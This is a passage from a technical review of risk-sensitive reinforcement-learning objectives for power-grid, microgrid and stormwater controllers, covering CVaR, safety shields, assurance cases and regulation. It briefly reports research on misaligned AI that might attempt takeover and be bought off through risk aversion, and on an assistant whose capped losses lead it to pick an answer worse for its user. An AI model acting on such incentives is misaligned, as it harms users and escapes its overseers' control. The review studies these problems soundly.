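But at that price, the plan that limited shortages to 0.5% of hours would have been cheaper still. It saved less supply than the CVaR plan but needed only about 57 extra megawatt-hours of generation for each megawatt-hour saved. An operator who cares only about total lost supply should put the full value of that supply in the objective and minimise the average. CVaR is worth its extra cost only if the operator also cares how concentrated the losses are. The model probably exaggerates that cost, because it includes the cost of all the gas plants' output, even when demand is too low to use it.

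### Microgrids and local networks

Three studies trained controllers by reinforcement learning for smaller power systems, all in simulation. Harris, in *Risk-Sensitive Microgrid Management Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, used a year of solar and demand data from a house in Austin, Texas, and simulated a 13.5 kilowatt-hour battery. The baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The risk-sensitive version added a CVaR term for the worst 10% of days. Harris tested both on 60 days held out from training, along with a controller that knew the future perfectly:

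| Controller | Average daily cost, $ | Average cost of the worst 10% of days, $ | Peak draw from the grid, kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 22.05 | 28.15 | 3.86 |
| PPO with CVaR | 21.67 | 26.45 | 3.10 |
| Perfect forecasts | 20.14 | 24.38 | 2.95 |

The CVaR term cut the cost of the worst days by 6% and the peak draw by 20%. It also lowered the average cost by 1.7%. No policy can have a lower average cost than the best risk-neutral one, so standard PPO had not found that policy, and the comparison cannot show how much risk aversion adds to the average cost. Harris's formulas apply CVaR to the return, where higher is better. Taken literally, they would penalise the cheapest days, so the program presumably reversed the sign. The tests included no deliberately extreme events. The worst tenth of the 60 days was six expensive days in a house that stayed connected to the grid, and neither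 PPO controller caused a blackout.

Zhang, Zhao and Guo, in *Risk-Aware Power System Real-Time Economic Dispatch via Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a standard local network with 33 connection points, one gas turbine, four wind turbines and two batteries. The controller sets the output of each turbine and battery every 15 minutes. It learns 32 quantiles of the return and averages them, giving more weight to the low ones. At a risk setting of 0.75, the 1% quantile gets about 4.3 times its usual weight and the 99% quantile about an eighth. If returns are normally distributed, this weighted average equals the mean minus 0.75 standard deviations.

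Zhang and colleagues tested their controller at risk-aversion settings of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95 on 2,000 runs, against two standard risk-neutral algorithms. It did better than both even at 0, so part of its advantage came from learning the whole distribution of outcomes rather than from risk aversion. Higher settings improved results in the bad runs, and 0.75 had a better average than 0.5. The controller set to 0.95 had the highest reward in training but did worse than the one set to 0.75 in the test, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting to rare bad outcomes. They plot these results but don't give the numbers. They drew wind and demand from historical records, did not single out extreme events, and do not say whether the test days also appeared in training. With only 32 quantiles, the method could hardly capture outcomes that occur in much less than 3% of runs.

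Extreme weather is the explicit subject of Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Driven Microgrid Dispatch Under Extreme Weather Events*. Their simulated microgrid controller observes risk scores calculated from wind, rain and temperature, and pays a CVaR penalty for severe weather. They compared the full version with versions that lacked one or both parts:

| Version | Cost per kWh | Resilience index | Standard deviation of reward |
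|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.12 | 92.6% | 0.48 |
| Without the CVaR penalty | 3.05 | 71.4% | 1.32 |
| Without the weather thresholds | 3.68 | 79.2% | 0.71 |
| Risk-neutral | 3.41 | 58.6% | 1.89 |

On these figures, costs were 2% higher and resilience was 21 percentage points higher with the CVaR penalty, but there are strong reasons to doubt that the penalty caused the improvement. The formula applies CVaR to the weather rather than to cost or lost supply. The controller cannot change the weather, so the penalty is the same whatever it does and cannot affect which action it chooses. The paper does not define its resilience index, and its selection of cities left only 100 weather samples. It counts weather above the 90th percentile as extreme, and about 10% of training episodes included such weather, so the controller had trained on the kind of event it was supposed to withstand.

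These three studies support the conclusion that giving bad runs more weight can improve results on ordinary bad days, but none of them measured a rare disaster. Sometimes the results improved without worsening the average, because the baseline was poorly trained. The simulated inverter controllers described earlier did slightly worse in the median case and better in the worst cases, which is closer to the trade-off expected along a frontier.

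### Stormwater tanks

In older cities, storm runoff can push untreated sewage into rivers. Smith and Chapman note that large, infrequent overflows are believed to do disproportionately more ecological harm than small, frequent ones, which is a reason to look beyond the average volume. They simulate two tanks joined by a pump and score controllers by the volume discharged to the combined sewer in a four-hour storm. The best controller under entropic risk took 10 minutes to calculate on 30 processor cores. The CVaR controller took 136 hours on the same cores because its calculation has to keep track of the volume already discharged.

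Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, asked how full a similar pair of tanks, joined by a valve, can safely be when a storm begins. For each run, they recorded the greatest height by which the water exceeded either tank's limit. A starting condition is safe if some controller can keep the CVaR of that height below a chosen value, such as one foot. The engineer decides how cautious to be by choosing q, the fraction of worst outcomes that CVaR averages. This choice can range from risk-neutral to worst-case analysis (*A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, 2019).

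To avoid tracking extra state, Chapman and colleagues used an upper limit on CVaR. If gₜ is the excess height at step t, then for any θ of at least 1

CVaR(max gₜ) ≤ (1/θ) log( (1/q) · E[Σ exp(θgₜ)] )

The exponential makes the highest level dominate the sum, so the sum can be used in place of the maximum. Because q, the fraction of worst storms considered, appears only as a divisor, the same ordinary dynamic-programming calculation works for every degree of caution. With θ = 22, considering the worst 0.1% of storms instead of the worst 5% raises the limit by log(50)/22, or about 0.18 feet.

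This shortcut makes the method overly cautious. It recognised between 66% and 84% of the starting conditions that were safe in simulation with the same controller, so an operator relying on it would sometimes drain a tank unnecessarily. The share was lowest when safety was assessed over the worst 0.1% of runs with 1.5 feet of excess permitted. Chapman and colleagues did not compare the result with a risk-neutral controller, so their study does not show how risk aversion affected average performance. They designed and tested the controller with the same distribution of runoff, based on simulations of a single design storm, and did not test it on a storm outside that distribution.

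### Safety from structure instead of the objective

Some of the protection in these studies did not depend on risk weights. Khojaste and colleagues found that no plan could avoid shortages entirely with 13 gas plants, but one could with 14. Malik (2026) similarly argues more generally, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, that safety in grid control should come from the system's architecture rather than from increasingly complex rewards.

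The mildest structural measure is a *constraint on expected cost*. The designer maximises the average return subject to

E[C] ≤ d

where C is a separate safety cost, such as lost supply, and d is the amount the operator will tolerate. Khojaste and colleagues' limit on average lost supply is an example. A computer usually solves such a problem by searching for the price on C at which the best policy just meets the limit. The result is a risk-neutral controller with a higher price on lost supply, so this measure changes how the operator states a preference and not what kind of preference it is.

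Grid operators rely on a stricter rule called N-1, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any one component. To check it, Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*, remove one transmission line at a time from a simulated grid and count the lines that would then overload. The rule does not use probabilities, so a line that fails once a century gets the same protection as one that fails every winter, which no penalty on average or variance would provide. For the same reason, the rule gives no protection against two simultaneous failures, however likely they are in a storm. Covering every pair in a grid with 1,000 components would mean checking 499,500 cases in addition to the 1,000 single losses.

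The rule can also be part of the objective. Papadopoulos and colleagues lower the reward for each existing overload and each overload that losing a line would cause, and raise it when the grid damps oscillations faster. On a test grid with nine connection points, a controller trained with this reward damped oscillations notably better than one trained only to avoid overloads, with negligible violations of line limits.

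### A shield on a simulated grid

A *shield* checks each action before the equipment carries it out. In Malik's system, a learned policy proposes an action and the shield simulates the grid one step ahead. If any line would exceed its limit, the shield blocks the action and substitutes another, such as doing nothing. The policy learns only from the reward and receives no information about the shield.

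Malik trained controllers on a small simulated grid and tested them in runs of up to 200 steps, first in normal operation and then after forcing a line out of service. The training apparently did not include outages. Malik then moved the controllers to a larger grid without retraining them. One version is hierarchical, and its policy chooses among a few high-level goals instead of individual control settings.

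| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Shield interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Unshielded | 164 | 92% | – |
| Normal operation | Shielded | 188 | 89% | Not reported |
| Normal operation | Random safe actions | 102 | 96% | Not reported |
| Line outage | Unshielded | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Line outage | Shielded | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Line outage | Hierarchical, shielded | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
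| Larger grid | Unshielded | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| Larger grid | Hierarchical, unshielded | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| Larger grid | Hierarchical, shielded | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

After an outage, the ordinary controller survived three times as long with the shield. In normal operation, the shield also raised the average reward by about a third. But it did not provide the hard guarantee that Malik describes. The shielded controller's peak loading after an outage still averaged 114% of the limit, probably because the outage had already overloaded lines or left no permitted action that would relieve them.

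In the best result after an outage, the shield intervened only once in every four runs, so most of the improvement must have come from the hierarchical policy. Malik did not report how that policy performed after an outage without a shield, so the test does not show how much each contributed. On the larger grid, the shield lowered the hierarchical controller's peak loading from 98% to 87%. However, the plain unshielded controller also survived every run there, with a peak of 88%, which does not fit Malik's conclusion that such controllers are insufficient. The runs were also short, since 200 steps are less than 17 hours if each step lasts five minutes, as in RL2Grid. Most of the averages come from 20 or 30 runs, too few to learn much about rare failures.

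### What a shield leaves to the objective

An objective can affect a controller only through training, so a trained policy may still propose a disastrous action in an unfamiliar state, however large the penalty for a blackout. A shield can block that action because it checks each proposal against the current state of the grid. This check does not depend on how the policy learned or whether anyone estimated the probability of the situation.

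A shield does not rank the actions it permits, though. In Malik's normal-operation test, a controller that chose randomly among safe actions survived 102 steps, while the learned policy with a shield survived 188. The objective must rank the permitted actions, and risk aversion can matter a great deal in that ranking. Suppose a shield permits any action that it predicts will keep every line below 98% of its limit, and that the true loading differs from the prediction by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A risk-neutral controller that always runs at 98% because it is cheapest will then exceed the limit in about 2.3% of steps, and almost certainly at least once in 200 steps. A penalty on large losses gives the controller an incentive to stay further below the limit.

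A shield that checks only one step ahead also misses dangers that develop slowly. The battery controller that covered the whole shortage and ran out after four hours would have passed every check except the last. Malik acknowledges this problem for overloads that build up gradually and suggests simulating several steps. A longer simulation would help, but it would depend more on forecasts, and someone would again have to decide how much risk to accept in those forecasts.

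The shield also checks only what its model contains. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that a grid can have every line within its limit and still be slow to damp oscillations. Before the blackout of mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, operators had acted to calm such oscillations. According to the official investigation they cite, those actions appear to have contributed to a rapid rise in voltage, after which generators disconnected in a cascade. A shield that simulated only line loadings might have approved all of the operators' actions. A controller trained with a risk-sensitive objective on the same simulator would have had the same limitation, but one trained on a fuller model could at least steer the grid away from poorly damped states before a shield had to block an action.

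Finally, there may be no safe action left. A shield that then defaults to "do nothing" does so without comparing the consequences, and doing nothing while a line overheats may be the worst option. Choosing between accepting a brief overload, disconnecting a district and risking a regional blackout requires a ranking of bad outcomes, which only an objective provides.

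## Where AI assurance has argued for risk-sensitive objectives

Designers choose the training objective, but someone else, such as a regulator or a utility's safety engineer, usually decides whether the controller may run. That person needs an *assurance case*, also called a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A controller that is safe at one plant therefore needs a new or revised case before it moves to another.

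### What an assurance case must show

An assurance case starts from a claim, such as "this controller will black out the district in fewer than one month in 10,000". Engineers break the claim into smaller ones and support each with test results, proofs or records. AMLAS is a six-stage method for doing this alongside the development of a machine-learning component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

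| Stage | What the engineers do | Where the training objective enters |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Derive safety requirements from the hazards of the whole system | It does not |
| Requirements | Translate them into requirements for the learned policy | They identify violations that conflict with the policy's main goal |
| Data management | Plan the training, the internal tests and an independent verification | They decide how to track rewards during training |
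| Learning | Design the reward, train candidates and test them | They record the reward function, and any separate cost function, in a log |
| Verification | A separate team tests the policy in dangerous situations | The team looks for behaviour that earns reward but is unsafe |
| Deployment | Test the policy inside the full system and log its errors | The log may expose more such behaviour |

Imrie and colleagues mention minimising the variance of returns as one option in safe reinforcement learning, but they do not recommend any particular objective. Their candidates may even have different reward functions, because they choose between them by how well they meet the safety requirements. The objective is used to produce a good candidate, and tests provide the evidence that it is good. A reviewer who reads in an assurance case that the designers penalised variance learns what they were trying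 to do, but would still need to see the measured spread of returns, because a larger penalty does not always make returns steadier.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, keep out of unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. The reward rises as the vehicle approaches the goal, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The policy passed the developers' 1,000 random tests and the verification team's 500. The verification team then ran 250 tests that started close to the obstacle, and judged that the policy failed two of the three requirements there.

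| | Requirement | Developers' random tests | Verifiers' random tests | Tests starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in a mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The first row is less conclusive than it seems. The typical sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points in 1,000 tests and 3 points in 250, so the true success rate could easily be below 60% in the random tests and above 60% near the obstacle.

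The second row has a worse problem, because the requirement applies to each mission but the test results are averages. If four missions in five spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and the fifth spent 60, the average would be 16, yet a fifth of all missions would break the requirement. The reward has the same weakness, because it penalizes one mission with 60 unsafe steps as much as twelve missions with 5 each, although only the 60-step mission breaks the requirement. A penalty that started at 20 steps would match the requirement better.

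The printed formulas also contain two small mistakes. The reward subtracts a negative penalty, which would make a collision worth 10 points, and the formulas for a final model check swap the codes for a collision and for reaching the goal. The results suggest that the program implemented both correctly. A reviewer can catch such mistakes only if the log includes the reward function, which is a good practical reason to include it.

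### How many runs the evidence takes

A variance penalty can make some testing much cheaper. To estimate an average to within ±e with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = (1.96σ/e)²

independent runs, where σ is the standard deviation of the result. Halving σ therefore cuts the number of runs to a quarter. For voltage controllers A and B, estimating the average to within half a minute would take 62 days of data for A and about 7,300 days, or 20 years, for B.

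Claims about rare failures do not benefit in this way. Suppose the assurance case has to show that a controller fails in fewer than 1 run in 10,000. The tester needs enough failure-free runs that a controller with exactly that failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of getting through them all:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 29,956 runs. The calculation does not use the standard deviation, so a controller with perfectly steady returns needs as many runs as an erratic one. A single failure raises the number to about 47,400. If the engineers retrain the controller in response, they must start counting again because it is a new controller.

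If each run is a month of grid operation, 30,000 runs would take 2,500 years, so the tester has to use a simulator. At 8,600 decisions a month and a hundredth of a second per decision, the simulation takes one processor 30 days. That is practical, but the results support a claim only about the simulated grid, and the assurance case needs separate evidence that the real grid behaves the same way.

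The objective can change the chance of passing the test, though not the test's length. A controller that fails once in 20,000 runs meets the requirement but has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. One that fails once in 100,000 runs has a 74% chance. An objective that gives rare failures extra weight could therefore be worth its drawbacks to a developer who must pass this test, even if the operator would have accepted the less cautious controller.

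Testers can shorten the work by making assumptions. Suppose a failure means exceeding a line's limit, which is five standard deviations above the average loading. If the loading follows a normal distribution, it exceeds the limit about once in 3.5 million readings. If the tester knows only the mean and variance, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that this happens at most once in 26 readings on average. Penalising the variance of the loading helps because it puts more standard deviations between the average and the limit. But the assurance case then depends on the distribution's shape far beyond any reading the engineers have collected.

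Concentrating the tests on dangerous conditions usually relies on weaker assumptions. If failures happen only in storms, and storms occur in at most 1% of runs, then the controller may fail in up to 1% of storms and still meet the requirement. Showing that takes 299 simulated storms without a failure. This cuts the number of runs a hundredfold, but it also requires defending the claims that the storm frequency is right and that nothing else causes a failure. Imrie and colleagues applied the same principle when they tested near the obstacle, and they found long stays in unsafe zones that the averages from the random tests had hidden.

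### Whose attitude to risk

Researchers in AI safety have discussed risk-sensitive objectives for at least a decade. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an influential early research agenda, listed them among several approaches to safe exploration, the problem of letting a learning system try new actions without causing a catastrophe. These objectives included optimising the worst case, limiting the probability of very bad performance and penalising variance. Other approaches included learning from demonstrations, exploring in simulation and human oversight. At the time, researchers had barely tried risk-sensitive objectives with deep neural networks, which many of the algorithms described earlier now use. Infrastructure designers train controllers mostly in simulators, so their concern has largely shifted from what a controller tries while learning to what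 it does afterwards.

A different argument starts from the person on whose behalf the AI decides. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, argues that facts have right answers but attitudes to risk do not, so an AI's attitude should match the decision-maker's. She measures the attitude by

−U″(x)/U′(x)

where U is the utility function and x is the level of loss. Matching it requires access to the value inside the AI system, knowledge of the decision-maker's own value, and some way to change the former.

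In some controllers, risk aversion is already an explicit setting. It equals θ if the controller was trained on entropic risk, and twice λ if it was trained with a variance penalty derived from utility. But two controllers that match at one level of loss may not match at others. Suppose both have a risk aversion of 0.01 per million dollars for small losses, so an operator who tested them on everyday decisions would see almost no difference. Given a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion, a mean-variance controller with λ = 0.005 treats the risk as equivalent to a certain loss of $6 million, while an entropic-risk controller with θ = 0.01 treats it as equivalent to a certain loss of $314 million.

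Paté-Cornell also assumes that the AI maximises expected utility and that every outcome can be measured in one unit, such as dollars. Controllers that minimise CVaR do not maximise the expectation of any utility function, so an operator would have to compare the chosen worst fraction of outcomes instead. Her four cases are a medical test, military drones, a sailing race and self-driving cars. In the first, a patient's mammogram and needle biopsy had left slight doubt, and an AI recommended a surgical test. She declined it because she was less risk-averse than the system and knew more about her own history. She was still free of cancer 25 years later. Paté-Cornell calls the decision right, although one good outcome cannot establish that.

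The self-driving car is the case most like a power grid, because other people share the risk. Paté-Cornell imagines a knob that lets passengers set the car's risk aversion, and asks who would be liable if the car crashed at a high-risk setting. A grid operator with such a knob would set the level of risk aversion for every household on the network.

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities considers how far an AI agent should follow its user's attitude to risk when developers and society also have a stake. It contrasts agents that act as proxies for their users, which should reproduce the user's attitude, with off-the-shelf tools, whose developers set the attitude to suit the tool's purpose. Developers have a stake because a reckless agent can expose them to legal and moral liability. Rethink Priorities also compares ways to teach an agent a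 user's attitude, including imitation of past choices, and argues that some methods of measuring people's attitudes are much more reliable than others.

A controller for a public utility fits the tool model better. Suppose there is a 1% chance this year of a blackout that would cost customers $1 billion and the utility at most $50 million. The expected loss is $10 million for customers and at most $0.5 million for the utility, so a $2 million precaution that removes the risk is well worth buying for the public but not for the utility. A controller that perfectly matched the utility's preferences would leave customers unprotected. Changing its risk sensitivity would be an indirect way to account for customers' losses, which the objective should have included.

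*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, also recommends risk aversion, but as a safeguard against AI systems that have goals their developers did not intend and might rebel. A system that values each additional resource less than the last would prefer a likely, modest payment to an uncertain takeover. In one example, an offer of about $394 is enough to outweigh a 50% chance of controlling the universe, even if the system thinks the payment has only a 51% chance of arriving. This argument is about the incentives of a misaligned system, so it gives no reason to choose a variance penalty for a pump controller.

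### An attitude that nobody set

Matching attitudes would be easier if the designer's setting determined how a controller behaves. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, show that it may not. They study agents that maximise expected total reward, which would normally make them risk-neutral. Each agent has a budget b that rises and falls with its rewards, and it must stop when the budget reaches zero. A loss larger than the budget costs the agent only what it has left, so a reward of R counts as

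max(−b, R)

This works like limited liability for a company. In their example, an AI assistant earns reward by satisfying a user, who ends the conversation if total satisfaction falls to zero. The assistant has a budget of 10 and one answer left to give:

| Answer | Possible rewards | True average | Average as the assistant counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
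| Moderate | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user on average, but the assistant gives the extremely detailed one because a loss of 100 counts as a loss of 10.

When many answers are still to come, an early end would also deprive the assistant of future rewards, which makes it more cautious. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget is risk-neutral. With a small budget, it tends to maximise its chance of survival when the horizon is long, and to ignore the size of possible losses when the horizon is short. In one of their calculations, the agent gave up a risky action when the horizon was extended from 100 steps to 200.

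A grid simulator can create a similar incentive if it ends each run at the moment of a blackout. The controller then receives no penalty for the days of restoration, and a blackout in one district may be penalized as heavily as one across a region. Discounting also reduces the weight of later outcomes, so the controller may accept a risk in exchange for a benefit within hours.

Engineers should therefore measure a controller's attitude to risk from its choices. For example, they could simulate situations where one action has a guaranteed cost and another has an even chance of costing 0 or 100. A risk-neutral controller would switch to the gamble once the guaranteed cost exceeded 50. If the controller switches at 60 instead, it behaves as though its θ were about 0.0082, regardless of the value in its configuration file. Repeating the test with low reserves, and near the end of a run, would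 show whether its attitude to risk changes.

According to Jarne Ornia and colleagues, a designer has to correct the problem by raising the reward for safer outcomes, because a larger penalty for a bad outcome has no effect once the loss exceeds the budget. Raising the reward is guaranteed to work only if two of the available actions have no outcomes in common. Lengthening the horizon also helps, but needs more computation.

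Designers of grid simulators can fix this more easily, because the cap in the paper comes from the agent's budget and a simulator doesn't need a cap. They can continue each run through the restoration, or penalize the agent for the full damage of the blackout at the last step. The paper's model is also simpler than any grid, with one resource, known probabilities and an agent that plans perfectly, so it is better evidence of which way risk attitudes shift than of how far they shift in a trained controller.

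### What official texts ask for

Governments have started to publish expectations for AI in infrastructure, mostly about how a system should behave and who should supervise it. Pendleton and colleagues compare the present to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

In April 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note for a future guide to AI in infrastructure. The note lists "deterministic behavior, explainability, graceful degradation, and fail-safe operation" as needs that the guide will address. It mentions verifiable performance guarantees only in an example about AI that predicts and maintains a system's stability, and it does not mention an objective function or a reward.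 NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last updated on 30 September 2026, still lists the concept note.

A deterministic controller takes the same action whenever it receives the same input. Engineers can achieve this with any training objective if they stop updating the policy and remove random choice from it. The controller's return can still have high variance because results will vary with the weather. Some risk-sensitive objectives even conflict with determinism, since the best policy under a strict limit on variance, or under a penalty on mean absolute deviation, may have to choose actions at random.

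Graceful degradation means that performance declines gradually as conditions get worse, and here the objective matters a great deal. Suppose two controllers face storms of four strengths:

| Storm | Probability | Loss, gradual controller | Loss, abrupt controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 9% | 1 | 0 |
| Strong | 0.9% | 10 | 0 |
| Extreme | 0.1% | 50 | 200 |
| Average | | 0.23 | 0.20 |
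| Variance | | 3.4 | 40 |

A risk-neutral designer would choose the abrupt controller. Any variance penalty with λ above about 0.0008 favours the gradual one, as does CVaR for the worst 0.1% of runs. The variance penalty gives the right answer here because the extreme storm is in the model and causes most of the variance.

Fail-safe operation depends on what the equipment does after the controller has failed, so it has to be designed into the plant. Guarantees also depend mostly on the system's structure, because an engineer can prove properties of the finished policy, or of a shield around it, without knowing which objective produced the policy. Convergence proofs for learning algorithms are usually weaker evidence, as in the superconductor study.

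NIST also published a draft revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) in September. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. The announced changes concern security measures, such as asset management and network monitoring, rather than the training of controllers.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in total, covers both security and physical safety. It advises operators to understand the technology, weigh the business case, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes. One of the risks it lists is model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. Drift also affects the objective,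 because a λ chosen from last year's trade-off between cost and risk may give a very different balance between them this year. The agencies also warn that operators may lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

The EU AI Act (2024) is binding law. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, it classes AI as high-risk if the AI is a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act allows such systems to run automatically, but providers must design them so that people can oversee them. Where relevant, this includes setting limits that the system cannot override. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation for a high-risk system must also describe what the provider designed it to optimise for.

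AMLAS-RL is more specific, because its log contains the reward function itself. Neither AMLAS-RL nor the AI Act prescribes an objective, and there are good reasons to leave that choice open. Different objectives can lead to the same controller, as when a risk-constrained linear regulator is an ordinary one with a larger penalty on deviations. Requiring a variance penalty would also have forced designers into the perverse choices described earlier.

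A more practical use of disclosure is to tell testers where to look. If the designers penalised variance and the controller tracks its accumulated reward, testers should check what it does after an unusually good start. If the designers minimised CVaR over the worst 10% of runs, testers should focus on events much rarer than that. If they used entropic risk, testers should ask how they chose the largest possible loss. Since no affordable field test can reveal failures as rare as 1 month in 10,000, this guidance may be more useful to a reviewer than another thousand ordinary runs.

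### Surprises outside the model

Sharma and Pursiainen have doubts about AI in crises that nobody modelled, and these doubts apply to every objective discussed so far. They argue that more advanced AI will not remove such surprises, because they arise from how infrastructure systems depend on one another. In a situation without adequate rules, an automated system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. A small fault can then spread, especially through electricity and communications, on which most other services depend.

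They propose matching the degree of autonomy to the task. They would allow full automation where people are too slow, such as balancing load within milliseconds, if other safeguards exist. In steady operation, a person should supervise and be able to take over. Restoring service after a failure should require a person's approval at each important step. In a crisis, people should set the AI's goals and limits.

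The objection is correct about what designers can prove with a risk-sensitive objective, but it is not a reason to prefer a risk-neutral one, because the expected return comes from the same simulator and omits the same events. The designer still has to choose an objective, and the useful comparison is how different controllers fail when something unexpected happens.

Some evidence suggests that caution about modelled risks also helps with unmodelled ones. In the offshore wind study, the CVaR plan, which focused on the worst 10% of hours, avoided most of the risk-neutral plan's supply losses in the years after those used to fit the model, probably because it had spare capacity. Such caution helps only when the unmodelled event calls for the same reserve. For example, spare gas capacity would not have helped against a cyberattack on the gas plants' control systems.

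Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that human oversight also has limits. In a crisis, stress and too much information narrow people's attention and make misjudgements more common. An operator who rarely runs the plant by hand will also be out of practice. Someone has to notice that the situation has become a crisis before an operator can take over, and a controller that keeps lines well below their limits and batteries partly charged gives that person more time.

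Under their division of labour, people choose the objective in any case. When operators set the goals and limits for a crisis, they decide how much ordinary performance to give up for protection against a bad outcome, and λ, θ or the worst fraction in CVaR expresses that decision. Nobody can correct it during millisecond balancing, so the operators have to make it and test its effects beforehand.
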